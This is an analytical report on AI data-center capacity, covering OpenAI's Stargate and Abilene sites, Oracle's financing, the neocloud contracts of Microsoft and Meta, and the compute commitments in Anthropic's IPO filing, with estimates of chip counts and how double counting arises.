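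The share of capacity that neoclouds supplied for Astra, OpenAI's largest training run, depends on the counting method. It is zero when capacity is credited to the owner of the chips, but all of it came from one neocloud when the builder is credited instead. Oracle named the model publicly, which suggests that a cloud provider can know what a customer is training, though Oracle may have learned this either from running the machines or from OpenAI.

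### Abilene within OpenAI's fleet

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total capacity was about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The estimate starts from OpenAI's disclosed power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into numbers of chips much as it does for CoreWeave.

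Spending offers another way to estimate OpenAI's computing capacity. OpenAI reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. At market prices for chip rental, that spending implies 1.64 million H100e at the end of 2025, close to the estimate from power. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the estimate is 384,000 H100e from power and 506,000 from spending.

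Abilene's first two buildings made up about 15 percent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. The site's share has grown since, but outsiders can't calculate it without an up-to-date total for the fleet. If OpenAI had kept all its other capacity and added more only at Abilene, its fleet would have reached about 2.5 million H100e by November 2026, and the completed Abilene site would have provided 41 percent of it. The real share is lower because OpenAI was also adding capacity elsewhere.

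OpenAI's main suppliers in 2026 were Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. CoreWeave received less than $510 million directly from OpenAI in 2025, or about 3 percent of OpenAI's cloud computing spending that year. Most of the capacity that came from neither CoreWeave nor Abilene must have come from Microsoft. Microsoft rents some of its chips from neoclouds, and the public record doesn't show how many of those OpenAI used.

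It is also unclear which capacity counts as part of OpenAI's fleet. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, using capacity that Epoch AI estimates at up to a quarter the size of OpenAI's own fleet. Epoch AI excludes this capacity from the fleet because OpenAI doesn't pay for it and may not be able to switch it to research. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, OpenAI has also received no share of Microsoft's revenue from it.

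### The $300 billion contract

The contract between Oracle and OpenAI became public in stages. In mid-2025 Oracle told US regulators that it had signed a cloud agreement worth more than $30 billion a year from its fiscal year 2028, which begins in June 2027. Oracle didn't name the customer, but ITPro's *Turns out OpenAI is the customer behind Oracle's mysterious $30 billion cloud* identified it as OpenAI. In September 2025 several news outlets reported a deal worth about $300 billion over five years. Data Center Frontier's *OpenAI and Oracle's $300B Stargate Deal* urged caution because neither company had published binding terms in a securities filing.

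An average of $60 billion a year is twice the amount in Oracle's filing. The two figures are compatible if payments start near $30 billion and rise as more sites open. Either amount is very large for Oracle, whose cloud infrastructure business earned $7.4 billion from all customers in the quarter to August 2026, a pace of just under $30 billion a year.

The contract covers roughly 4.5 gigawatts, according to *Oracle insists its $300B contract with OpenAI is on schedule*, a story from the technology news site The Register carried by Briefly. The figure alone doesn't show whether this is IT power or facility power, but the price makes IT power more likely. At Abilene's 2,060 watts per chip, 4.5 gigawatts of IT power would run about 2.2 million Blackwell chips, and $60 billion a year would be a little over $3 an hour for each. That is close to the $3 that Epoch AI assumed for CoreWeave's Blackwells.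 If the 4.5 gigawatts were facility power, the price would be more than $4 an hour, which is high for such a large customer. The comparison is rough because the later sites will use newer chips.

The 4.5-gigawatt contract is probably in addition to Abilene. Oracle said it had completed leases for an additional 4.5 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports*. Oracle's four other Stargate sites have a combined planned facility power of about 6.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that 1.4 gigawatts of IT power at the Shackelford County site requires about 2 gigawatts of facility power. At that ratio, the four sites would have about 4.8 gigawatts of IT power, close enough to 4.5 that they could account for the contract without Abilene.

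### The other Stargate sites

Epoch AI counted seven US sites under development in April 2026. The table updates its account where later information exists.

| Site | Builder | Planned chip owner | Planned facility power | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | Oracle | 1.2 GW | "Nearly complete" (November) |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle | 2 GW | First racks of chips due within weeks (November) |
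| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | Oracle | 2.2 GW | Under construction, with gas supply problems (September) |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Oracle | 1.3 GW | Foundation work (April) |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Oracle | 1.4 GW | Over 700 construction workers on site (June) |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | SoftBank | 1.2 GW | First building due by October |
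| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank | under 0.3 GW | Some land cleared (April) |

Abilene was apparently the only one of the seven sites with working chips on November 20. If the 4.5-gigawatt contract is separate from Abilene, Oracle had delivered almost none of that capacity by then, more than a year after signing. Epoch AI expected most of the sites to be finished in late 2028.

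Crusoe is the only builder in the table that is usually called a neocloud. Vantage, STACK and Related Digital develop data centers for other companies to fill. SB Energy belongs to SoftBank and builds energy projects as well as data centers. Stargate will therefore add very little to neocloud capacity when capacity is counted by who owns the chips, however large the project becomes.

Epoch AI projected 14.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e) for Oracle's four sites beyond Abilene, more than the roughly 13 million that Nvidia had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The projection assumes that chips keep getting more efficient, so that a gigawatt in 2028 provides more than twice the computing capacity of a gigawatt at Abilene. By September, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* had raised the projection for that site from 4.6 to 5.1 million H100e.

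Stargate has had setbacks, though Oracle disputes some of them. In February 2026 The Information reported that the joint venture behind the plan had stalled and had no staff. Construction continued because the sites depend on agreements between individual companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that the Abilene campus would pass 1 gigawatt of facility power in July 2026, but at the end of that month four buildings were running, with about 0.6 gigawatts, and the six running in September needed about 0.9 gigawatts.

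A site can miss an outsider's forecast without missing a contractual date. Oracle said that no site it needs for its commitments had been delayed, and that it had agreed on the delivery dates with OpenAI. Those dates aren't public, so the claim about delays is hard to test.

The clearest warning sign is in New Mexico, where Oracle sent a campus developer a notice of force majeure in September 2026. Force majeure is a contract clause that excuses a party from its obligations when events outside its control intervene. Wheatley (2026), in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*, explains that Oracle wanted to be able to postpone its payments if the campus misses its 2028 target, and was not trying to leave the deal. The site is to use gas-powered fuel cells, and the plan for supplying the gas had run into trouble. Oracle said the project was still on schedule,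 and its shares fell more than 3 percent.

OpenAI is also starting to lease directly from landlords. In August 2026 it signed a 20-year lease for a campus at a former uranium plant in Ohio, separate from the Lordstown campus. SB Energy will own and operate the new campus, which is to have at least 10 gigawatts of new energy infrastructure. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Nvidia is guaranteeing the first 4.25 gigawatts of data-center capacity and has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and no other tenant appears. The first 800 megawatts are due in 2028.

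The lease affects regulation as well as how capacity is counted. At Abilene, OpenAI gets its computing through Oracle, so a rule for cloud providers could apply to Oracle. If OpenAI leases a building itself and fills it with chips it controls, the site may have no cloud provider.

### How Oracle pays for it

Oracle has to buy the chips before OpenAI pays to use them. Epoch AI puts the cost of the complete Abilene campus at $31.2 billion, or about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. At that rate, another 4.5 gigawatts would cost about $170 billion. Landlords and their lenders pay for part of this. In Michigan, for example, Oracle lists equity from Related Digital and funds affiliated with the investment firm Blackstone, and long-term debt from investors led by funds managed by the large bond investor PIMCO. But most of the cost is for computing equipment, which the owner of the chips pays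 for.

Oracle's ordinary business can't cover such sums. In the fiscal year that ended in May 2026, its capital spending rose 162 percent to $55.7 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Its free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was minus $23.7 billion. In the next quarter it spent another $28.5 billion, though customers' advance payments covered about $10.5 billion of that.

Oracle has filled the gap by selling bonds and shares. In February 2026 it announced that it would raise up to $50 billion during the year. Its shares first rose, then closed lower after the company said it was "highly confident" that OpenAI could raise funds and meet its commitments. Roytburg (2026), in *Oracle said it was 'highly confident in OpenAI's ability to raise funds*, attributes the fall to this statement because it drew attention to Oracle's dependence on one customer.

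In June Oracle set out plans to raise a further $40 billion. It completed a $20 billion share sale over the summer and raised another $20 billion in debt and equity in November. On November 20 it announced that it had secured all the money it needs for the OpenAI contract, including financing from its suppliers. Dina (2026) notes in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* that Oracle also dismissed in advance any media report to the contrary, without naming any.

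Being fully funded means Oracle can pay for its side of the deal, but its income still depends on OpenAI paying for the capacity over many years. Oracle expects positive free cash flow starting in the second half of fiscal 2028 (December 2027 to May 2028) and aims for more than $30 billion the year after. Both targets assume sites open roughly on time, so its investors are worried about a gas pipeline in New Mexico. An analyst at the investment bank KeyBanc described Oracle's cash position as the most tenuous of all the major hyperscalers.

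### Oracle's other chips and customers

Oracle owns many chips outside Abilene. It delivered more than 300,000 GPUs between the end of May and early September 2026, of which 131,000 went to Abilene and the rest to other sites. Oracle (2026) reported a backlog of $664 billion at the end of August. If that figure includes OpenAI's whole $300 billion contract, OpenAI accounts for about 45 percent of the backlog.

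xAI, now SpaceXAI, earlier trained its Grok 2 model on Oracle's chips, according to Epoch AI. Two of the five main frontier developers have therefore trained a named model on Oracle's hardware.

Epoch AI estimates that Oracle bought 7 to 8 percent of Nvidia's AI chips in 2025. If Oracle bought the same share of everything Nvidia had sold by the end of that year, Oracle's whole fleet was roughly a million H100e, and Abilene's first two buildings made up a quarter of it. The real number could be well above or below that, because Oracle may have bought a different share in earlier years and some of its chips were still waiting for installation.

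Oracle's share of Nvidia's sales has probably risen since. At $30,000 to $40,000 each, 300,000 GPUs would cost $9 to $12 billion. That is 12 to 16 percent of Nvidia's $75.3 billion in data-center sales in the quarter to April 2026, when Oracle might have ordered chips for summer delivery.

But Oracle may not have bought all of those chips. Under what it calls "bring your own hardware", customers supply the chips and Oracle installs and runs them. AlphaSense's *Oracle Corp Earnings* reports that the vast majority of Oracle's new contracts in the quarter to August 2026 used either this arrangement or advance payment, and so need no extra capital from Oracle. A count of the chips Oracle owns will therefore miss customers' hardware, even though Oracle operates it and knows who owns it.

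## Nebius, Nscale, Lambda and IREN as suppliers to Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft and Meta own two of the world's largest fleets of AI chips, but both also rent from neoclouds. Besides CoreWeave, Microsoft's suppliers include Nebius, Nscale, Lambda, IREN and Chronoscale, according to CNBC reporting cited in EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026). Meta rents from Nebius and CoreWeave. Microsoft's contracts make neocloud capacity hard to count because Microsoft can rent the same chips out again under its own name.

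### Why the owners of large fleets also rent

Microsoft needed capacity sooner than it could build data centers. "We know we're behind. We do need to spend," finance chief Amy Hood said in October 2025 (Directions on Microsoft, 2025). Chief executive Satya Nadella planned to increase AI capacity by 80 percent that fiscal year and nearly double the company's data-center footprint over two years. A neocloud that already has a data center under construction can deliver capacity sooner than Microsoft can at a site where it has yet to start building. Nebius signed with Microsoft in September 2025 and promised the first capacity before the end of the year.

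Meta also wanted capacity quickly. When it placed its first order with Nebius in November 2025, Nebius planned to install everything within three months. According to TechInformed, Nebius told shareholders that its available capacity had limited the size of the order. Meta would probably have rented more if Nebius had had it.

Electricity is another reason, because former bitcoin miners such as IREN already have grid connections that can take years to obtain. Nscale leases its Texas site from Ionic Digital, another former miner. But neoclouds run short of power too. In October 2026 Microsoft pulled out of Nscale's planned data center at Loughton, near London, because the site's power connection had been delayed until the 2030s.

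Renting also shifts some of the fundraising to the supplier, though Microsoft provided much of the cash for its Nebius deal itself. Nebius said it would pay for Microsoft's building and chips with cash from the contract and debt secured against it (SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft turns to Nebius in nearly $20B AI infrastructure deal* (2025)). Nebius later disclosed in its annual report that Microsoft had agreed to pay nearly $7 billion upfront, about 40 percent of the contract, and owed up to $17.4 billion whether or not it used the chips (The Energy Mag's *Microsoft Committed $7 Billion Upfront in Nebius AI Deal* (2026)).

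The spending may also end up on Microsoft's books. In autumn 2026 Hood said that late deliveries from neoclouds had lowered Microsoft's spending on AI infrastructure, and the company cut its capital spending forecast for the year by $5 billion, according to ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026). Late deliveries would not reduce capital spending if Microsoft treated neocloud rent purely as a running cost, so it probably records at least some of these contracts as equipment leases, which accounting rules treat much like purchases.

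Microsoft's own explanation is flexibility. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company uses its own data centers, leased buildings and outside partners.

### The main contracts

| Supplier and customer | Signed | Value | Term | Location | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius, Microsoft | September 2025 | $17.4 billion, or $19.4 billion with extra services | 5 years | Vineland, New Jersey | – |
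| Nebius, Meta | November 2025 | about $3 billion | 5 years | – | – |
| Nebius, Meta | March 2026 | up to $27 billion | 5 years | Several sites | Includes Nvidia Vera Rubin |
| Nscale, Microsoft | September 2025 to April 2026 | up to about $43.8 billion | to December 2033 | Texas, Norway, Portugal, England | About 200,000 GB300, plus Rubin |
| Lambda, Microsoft | November 2025 | several billion dollars | Several years | – | Tens of thousands |
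| IREN, Microsoft | November 2025 | $9.7 billion | 5 years | Texas | – |

Microsoft's contracts with Nebius, Nscale and IREN total about $71 billion and run for five to eight years. That is a large sum for the neoclouds but a modest one for Microsoft, whose capital spending was $45.2 billion in the three months to September 2026. At that rate, Microsoft spends more than the three contracts' total value in five months.

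#### Nebius

Nebius gave no chip count for its Microsoft contract, but the price implies a rough figure. The contract is worth $17.4 billion over five years, or about $3.5 billion a year if spread evenly. At the $3 an hour per chip that Epoch AI assumed for CoreWeave, that would rent about 132,000 Blackwell chips, which would draw between 275 and 300 megawatts. Converge Digest reports that Nebius planned up to 300 megawatts for the New Jersey site, which is consistent with this estimate if the 300 megawatts is IT power. If it is facility power, the site would hold closer to 100,000 chips, and Microsoft would be paying about $4 an hour for each.

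Nebius (2025) announced the first Meta order with its third-quarter results. The second order, from March 2026, is nine times as large, but Meta is certain to receive only part of the capacity it covers. That part is $12 billion of dedicated capacity, which Nebius will provide from early 2027 and which includes one of the first large installations of Vera Rubin chips (SiliconANGLE's *Nebius secures $27B AI infrastructure commitment from Meta Platforms* (2026)).

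The other $15 billion works more like a guarantee. Nebius intends to sell that capacity to its ordinary cloud customers, and Meta has committed to buying what remains, according to Capacity's *Nebius inks $27bn AI cloud infrastructure deal with Meta* (2026). The guarantee makes it safer for Nebius to build, because the clusters will earn money even if few other customers come. Meta could end up using anywhere from $12 billion to $27 billion worth of capacity. Counting the full $27 billion as Meta's would include chips that Nebius hopes to rent to someone else.

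#### Nscale

Nscale's deal is the best documented of the group, because Nscale (2025) published chip numbers for each site:

| Site | Chips for Microsoft | Planned start | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 104,000 GB300 | Third quarter of 2026 | Microsoft passed on a larger second phase |
| Narvik, Norway | 52,000 GB300 | – | Over 30,000 Rubin chips added for 2027 |
| Loughton, England | 23,000 GB300 | First quarter of 2027 | Microsoft withdrew |
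| Sines, Portugal | 12,600 GB300 | First quarter of 2026 | – |

The GB300 is a later version of the GB200 used at Abilene, with about the same 8-bit speed. The four sites total 191,600 GB300s, which Nscale rounded to 200,000. Without Loughton, the total is 168,600. Nscale began the Narvik project in a joint venture with the Norwegian company Aker and absorbed the venture in 2026. Nscale (2026) announced the Rubin extension at Narvik in April.

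Nscale also plans to install more than 66,000 Vera Rubin chips in Portugal from late 2027, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO*. These are probably for Microsoft too.

Press estimates of the original deal's value differ widely. The Financial Times put it at up to $14 billion, according to National Technology News' *Nscale strikes multi-billion Microsoft deal for Nvidia AI chips*, while Techzine's *Nscale signs mega contract with Microsoft for AI data centers* gives up to $24 billion. The lower estimate probably covers only the two new sites, in Texas and Portugal, and the higher one all four. The Norwegian contract was worth $6.2 billion for 52,000 chips, or about $119,000 per chip. At that price, the 116,600 chips in Texas and Portugal would cost $13.9 billion, and the 200,000 chips across all four sites would cost $23.8 billion.

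When Nscale filed to sell shares in September 2026, it gave a larger total for its signed Microsoft orders of up to about $43.8 billion, excluding optional expansions (金融界's *微软(MSFT.US)放弃Nscale数百亿美元潜在扩容订单，AI数据中心建设与算力需求面临重新定价* (2026)). Those orders made up a little over two fifths of the roughly $103 billion of contracts in the filing, and Anthropic accounts for much of the rest. Nscale signed the Microsoft orders before the Loughton withdrawal, so the $43.8 billion may include chips that Microsoft no longer wants there.

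The second phase in Texas shows how planned capacity can fall through. Nscale announced in October 2025 that Microsoft had an option on another 700 megawatts from late 2027. On November 5, 2026, Reuters reported that Microsoft had declined the option and that the existing Texas contract would continue (EconoTimes' *Microsoft Passed on Nscale's Texas AI Expansion Option, Reuters Reports* (2026)). Nscale corrected its announcement the same day, withdrawing the sentence about the option as wrong. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, since Microsoft can't have declined an option it never held. Under either account, the 700 megawatts should not count as capacity for Microsoft. A person familiar with the matter said Nscale was already talking to other large customers about the space.

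#### Lambda and IREN

Much less is public about Lambda. It announced a multibillion-dollar agreement with Microsoft for tens of thousands of Nvidia chips but did not give an exact value or list the sites, so there is no good way to estimate its capacity.

IREN's $9.7 billion contract covers four data centers in Texas, Horizon 1 to 4. It would pay for about 74,000 Blackwell chips, calculated the same way as for Nebius.

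### Who gets credit for the chips at Sines

At Sines, a port on Portugal's Atlantic coast, Nscale installs the 12,600 GB300 chips in a building it rents from Start Campus, a data-center developer. Nscale sells Microsoft a service rather than the machines, and it borrows to equip its sites, as it did with about $3 billion of loans for chips in Texas and North Carolina. It therefore presumably owns the chips at Sines as well. Microsoft can use the rented chips itself or offer them to customers of Azure, its cloud. Jon Tinter, a Microsoft executive, described the wider deal as infrastructure "for our customers".

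The 12,600 chips provide about 32,000 H100e. Suppose that an AI developer rents all of them through Azure. The same machines then appear in different places depending on the count:

| Method | Credited to neoclouds | Credited to Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| By chip owner | 32,000 H100e | 0 |
| By the developer's list of suppliers | 0 | 32,000 H100e |
| Both lists added together | 32,000 H100e | 32,000 H100e |

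The last row shows 64,000 H100e, twice what is in the building. Each of the first two rows is correct for its own purpose, but combining them counts the same capacity twice. Someone might do this, for instance, by taking the developer's capacity from Microsoft and then adding Nscale's fleet as a separate neocloud contribution.

The error would be large if it affected all of these contracts. Nscale's remaining GB300 orders come to about 427,000 H100e, and the rough estimates for Nebius and IREN add about 335,000 and 187,000. The total for Microsoft is about 950,000 H100e, excluding any Rubin chips, Lambda and CoreWeave. That is more than half of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

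Finding out who ultimately uses the chips is harder than avoiding double counting. The chips serve a frontier developer if Microsoft rents them to OpenAI, but not if Microsoft uses them for its office software. Even when OpenAI does use neocloud chips this way, its supplier list would contain only Microsoft. Nscale also promised that Sines would offer European customers computing under EU control, so some users may be European companies or public bodies. Nscale may know only that its customer is Microsoft, which matters for any rule that requires a provider to identify its customers.

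Meta's contracts are simpler to count because Meta is itself a frontier developer and can't resell the chips through a cloud division. The capacity it takes from Nebius therefore counts as neocloud capacity supplied to a frontier developer, however Meta uses it.

### How much is running

All four companies have contracted for far more than they operate. They report their progress in different units, so the gaps are only roughly comparable:

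| Supplier | Contracted or planned | In operation |
|---|---|---|
| Nebius | 5 GW target for contracted power | Roughly 180–280 MW, second quarter of 2026 (estimate) |
| Nscale | About 380 MW of GB300 chips for Microsoft, plus Rubin | 30 MW, October 2025 |
| IREN | Over $4 billion a year of cloud revenue | $0.8 billion a year, third quarter of 2026 |
| Lambda | Tens of thousands of chips for Microsoft | – |

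Nebius's AI cloud earned $575 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to the investment platform Webull, which also reported the company's new target of 5 gigawatts of contracted power. If customers paid $3 an hour for every chip, that revenue would require about 87,500 Blackwell chips, or about 180 megawatts. CoreWeave earned about $2.1 million per megawatt that quarter, and at that rate Nebius would need about 280 megawatts. On these estimates, Nebius was running around 5 percent of the power it aims to have under contract. These figures cover all of its customers, and it probably charges small ones more per chip than it charges Microsoft or Meta.

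Nscale is further behind. Techzine reported that it operated one 30-megawatt site in Norway when it signed the expanded Microsoft deal. In March 2026, a Nscale press release carried by AAP put the company's "current capacity" at over 1 gigawatt. Capacity can hardly have grown more than thirtyfold in five months, so that figure must include sites that Nscale had only planned or secured. The headline of The Information's *How Nscale’s Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* indicates that much of the promised capacity was still unbuilt when the company prepared to sell shares. Nscale also lost $1.02 billion in six months (Rijo, 2026, *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months on the road to a NYSE listing*), so it depends on lenders and investors to finish the work.

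IREN's cloud revenue nearly tripled in the third quarter of 2026, to $200 million. Microsoft accepted Horizon 1 in August, later than planned because equipment was in short supply. IREN has moved its target of more than $4 billion a year in revenue from the end of 2026 to January or February 2027.

Satellite images suggest more delays are coming. The research firm Aterio found no backup generators or cooling equipment at Horizon 4 on October 21, ServerNews reports. In New Jersey, the developer DataOne is constructing a second building for Nebius's Microsoft contract, and Aterio expects about 140 megawatts there to be delayed until 2027. DataOne had trouble getting permits for its generators and then for the fuel cells it chose instead. If the site totals 300 megawatts, nearly half of it may be late.

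Customers also cause some delays. CNBC reported that Microsoft had asked for better networking equipment in some of IREN's capacity, which pushed the start of service into early 2027. IREN blamed its suppliers' schedules and a design change by a customer it didn't name.

Microsoft is reconsidering how much capacity it rents. It is reviewing projects with IREN, Nebius and Nscale and dropping some it considers risky, according to EconoTimes' *IREN and Microsoft Revise Texas Data Center Schedule; Delays Possible* (2026). CNBC's sources said it had not decided which suppliers to stop using. Signed contracts limit how quickly Microsoft can cut back, particularly where it must pay whether or not it uses the capacity, as with Nebius. It can more easily decline new orders and options, so the neoclouds' planned growth is at greater risk than their current capacity.

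### Is any of this capacity for training?

None of the companies announced that the chips were reserved for training. The news article *Nebius Secures $17.4B Microsoft Deal for AI Infrastructure in NJ* (Brexton, 2025) gives the most specific description of Nebius's contract with Microsoft. It mentions "training and inference", which covers almost any use of an AI chip. Nscale said the Loughton chips would power Azure services, which is just as broad.

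Meta's purpose is a little easier to guess, because Bloomberg's *Meta to Spend Up to $27 Billion on Nebius AI Infrastructure* (2026) links the March order to Meta's effort to compete with the best models in the industry. Training would fit that aim, but so would experiments or inference, as with Meta's CoreWeave order. The contract calls the capacity "dedicated", which means the chips are reserved for Meta but doesn't indicate what Meta will use them for.

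Microsoft rented capacity from Oracle for inference, under a multi-year arrangement that supported conversational searches in Bing. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that Microsoft was winding the arrangement down. It shows that Microsoft also rents outside capacity to serve users, but it is not a reliable guide to how Microsoft uses the neocloud chips.

The request for better networking at IREN is only weak evidence of training, because large models also run across many linked chips when serving users.

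Several of the sites are big enough for a frontier training run by Microsoft or a customer. The 104,000 chips planned for Texas equal about 263,000 H100e. Using 16-bit numbers at 40 percent of peak speed, as in the earlier examples, they would complete 10²⁶ operations in about 11 days. Even the 12,600 chips at Sines could do it in about three months if one user had all of them on a single fast network.

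## Anthropic's suppliers: three large clouds, neoclouds and SpaceX

Microsoft and Meta rent from neoclouds to supplement their own large fleets, but Anthropic has almost no fleet of its own. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, but only $482 million on property and equipment. When Anthropic prepared to go public, it had to describe its largest supply contracts to investors, which produced a rare list of one frontier developer's suppliers.

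Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US regulators require before a share sale, is dated October 26. Anthropic amended it at least three times before it took effect on November 18, the day Anthropic (2026) set the share price. Some figures differ between versions. For example, Google's minimum rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in one week, as Rijo (2026) noted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Unless otherwise dated, the figures for the large clouds below come from reports on the November 2 version, and the overall total from the November 10 version.

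### Who Anthropic has promised to pay

| Supplier | Commitment | Period | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Owed whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Owed whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | As above, but Anthropic can cancel capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |
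| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Nscale | up to $44.6 billion | Six years | Depends on Nscale finding the money to build |
| Lambda | about $41 billion | – | $34.9 billion depends on a building lease |
| Akamai | about $11.6 billion | Seven years | – |

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the terms for the three large clouds, and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) gives the terms for SpaceXAI. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference.

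The Lambda figure is inferred from a draft of the filing, which put Nscale and Lambda together at up to $86 billion, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter that relayed the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Subtracting Nscale's $44.6 billion leaves about $41 billion for Lambda. The public version, filed on October 26, probably kept the draft figure. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases in that version, of which $389.9 billion was for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. That leaves about $85 billion for all other suppliers, close to the draft's $86 billion for Nscale and Lambda.

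Anthropic's prospectus omits some supply contracts. It doesn't mention Akamai, which mainly speeds up and protects websites and also runs a general-purpose cloud, although Akamai disclosed its contract in its own filings. CoreWeave's contract with Anthropic is in neither company's regulatory filings. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with filings by its suppliers, investors and hosts, and found that only 4 of 18 relationships were named on both sides. Suppliers mostly named Anthropic when the contract was large compared with their own revenue. Akamai's contract is worth about 39 percent of its revenue each year, so it had to tell its shareholders. Google's is worth about 4 percent of the revenue of its parent company, Alphabet, which refers only to "a private company". Small, publicly traded neoclouds are therefore more likely than large clouds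 to reveal a contract of a given size.

Dollars are also an imperfect measure of capacity. Amazon has agreed to supply up to five gigawatts of new capacity, according to Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. w.media's *Anthropic strikes US$ 35 billion cloud deal with Lambda* reports that Nscale's contract is for over 400 megawatts at a West Virginia site that should open in 2027. Anthropic would pay Nscale up to about $19 million a year per megawatt, while dividing Amazon's $110 billion minimum by five gigawatts and ten years gives only about $2 million. This calculation exaggerates the price difference, because Nscale's figure is a maximum and Anthropic would owe Amazon far more than the minimum if it took all five gigawatts. Comparing the two dollar amounts therefore makes Nscale look like a larger supplier than it is.

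### The neocloud share

Nscale and Lambda are the two neoclouds with known amounts. Their share of Anthropic's commitments ranges from 1 to 18 percent, depending on what else is in the total:

| What is counted | Total | Nscale and Lambda | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud contracts with the first six suppliers above | $482.7 billion | $86 billion | 18% |
| All purchase and lease obligations | $900.9 billion | $86 billion | 10% |
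| All obligations except five-year chip leases | $775.7 billion | $86 billion | 11% |
| All obligations plus Google chips planned for 2028 to 2031 | $1,026–1,051 billion | $86 billion | 8% |
| Only commitments that are neither conditional nor open to termination (November 2) | $681.6 billion | about $6 billion | 1% |

The $900.9 billion covers buildings, power and leased chips as well as cloud contracts. How chips are counted changes the share only slightly. Leaving out the $125.2 billion of rent for leased chips raises it by about 1.5 percentage points. Anthropic also expects to pay $125 to $150 billion for capacity on Google's own chips, an amount it leaves out of its table of obligations. Adding that amount lowers the share by about one percentage point.

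On November 2, Anthropic disclosed that $213.8 billion of its commitments, then $895.4 billion in all, either depended on future events or could be terminated. Two neoclouds, Nscale and Lambda, account for $79.5 billion of that amount. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Nscale has to make its "best efforts" to obtain financing, and $34.9 billion of Lambda's contract ends if Lambda fails to secure its building. The $79.5 billion is about a tenth of Anthropic's total commitments but more than a third of those that are conditional or terminable.

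The doubts have some basis. Anthropic's contract is worth about 23 times Nscale's revenue each year, so Nscale can't pay for the site out of its existing business. Nick Patience, an industry analyst, wrote on November 19 that Lambda had missed its lease deadline and that Anthropic could now terminate the $34.9 billion portion. He also reported that Nvidia would support neoclouds only once they had their own financing and working capacity. The Lambda site is in Nueces County, Texas, where the infrastructure company Hut 8 is developing the building and Nvidia reportedly holds the lease, according to w.media. If so, Nvidia can influence whether Lambda gets the building, and it also wants to sell the chips that would go inside.

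Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote in October that lenders had almost stopped funding companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centers. SpaceX competes with those companies to sell capacity to Anthropic, so Musk has an interest in making this claim, but it is consistent with the high interest rates that CoreWeave has had to pay.

The neocloud share could also be too low. Some of Microsoft's $44.9 billion may pay for chips that Microsoft rents from neoclouds. If all of it did, the neocloud share of the six cloud contracts would rise from 18 to 27 percent, but that is an unlikely upper limit. Anthropic also has smaller deals. The Next Web (2026) reported one for $10 billion with a week-old cloud start-up. Every additional $9 billion that goes to neoclouds raises their share of the $900.9 billion by about one percentage point.

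### Fluidstack and Anthropic's own data centers

Fluidstack, a neocloud that started in Britain, works closely with Anthropic but is not in the table. It reportedly owns chips that Anthropic uses at Lake Mariner, a campus in western New York owned by the former bitcoin miner TeraWulf. This is ordinary neocloud supply, with Fluidstack operating the chips and TeraWulf as landlord.

Fluidstack has a different role in Anthropic Direct, Anthropic's program for setting up its own data centers. In this program, Anthropic leases the chips itself and places them in buildings that other companies develop and run for it alone. Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic names Fluidstack as a provider of development and operating services, and that the first of these data centers opened in 2026. Anthropic secures buildings and power early and chooses the chips later, when it knows more about what it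 needs.

Anthropic is taking on this work partly because it wanted more capacity than the large clouds were willing to provide, according to Parekh. The other reason is that it depends on companies that sell competing AI models. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own computing needs first and could learn about its business from the capacity it uses.

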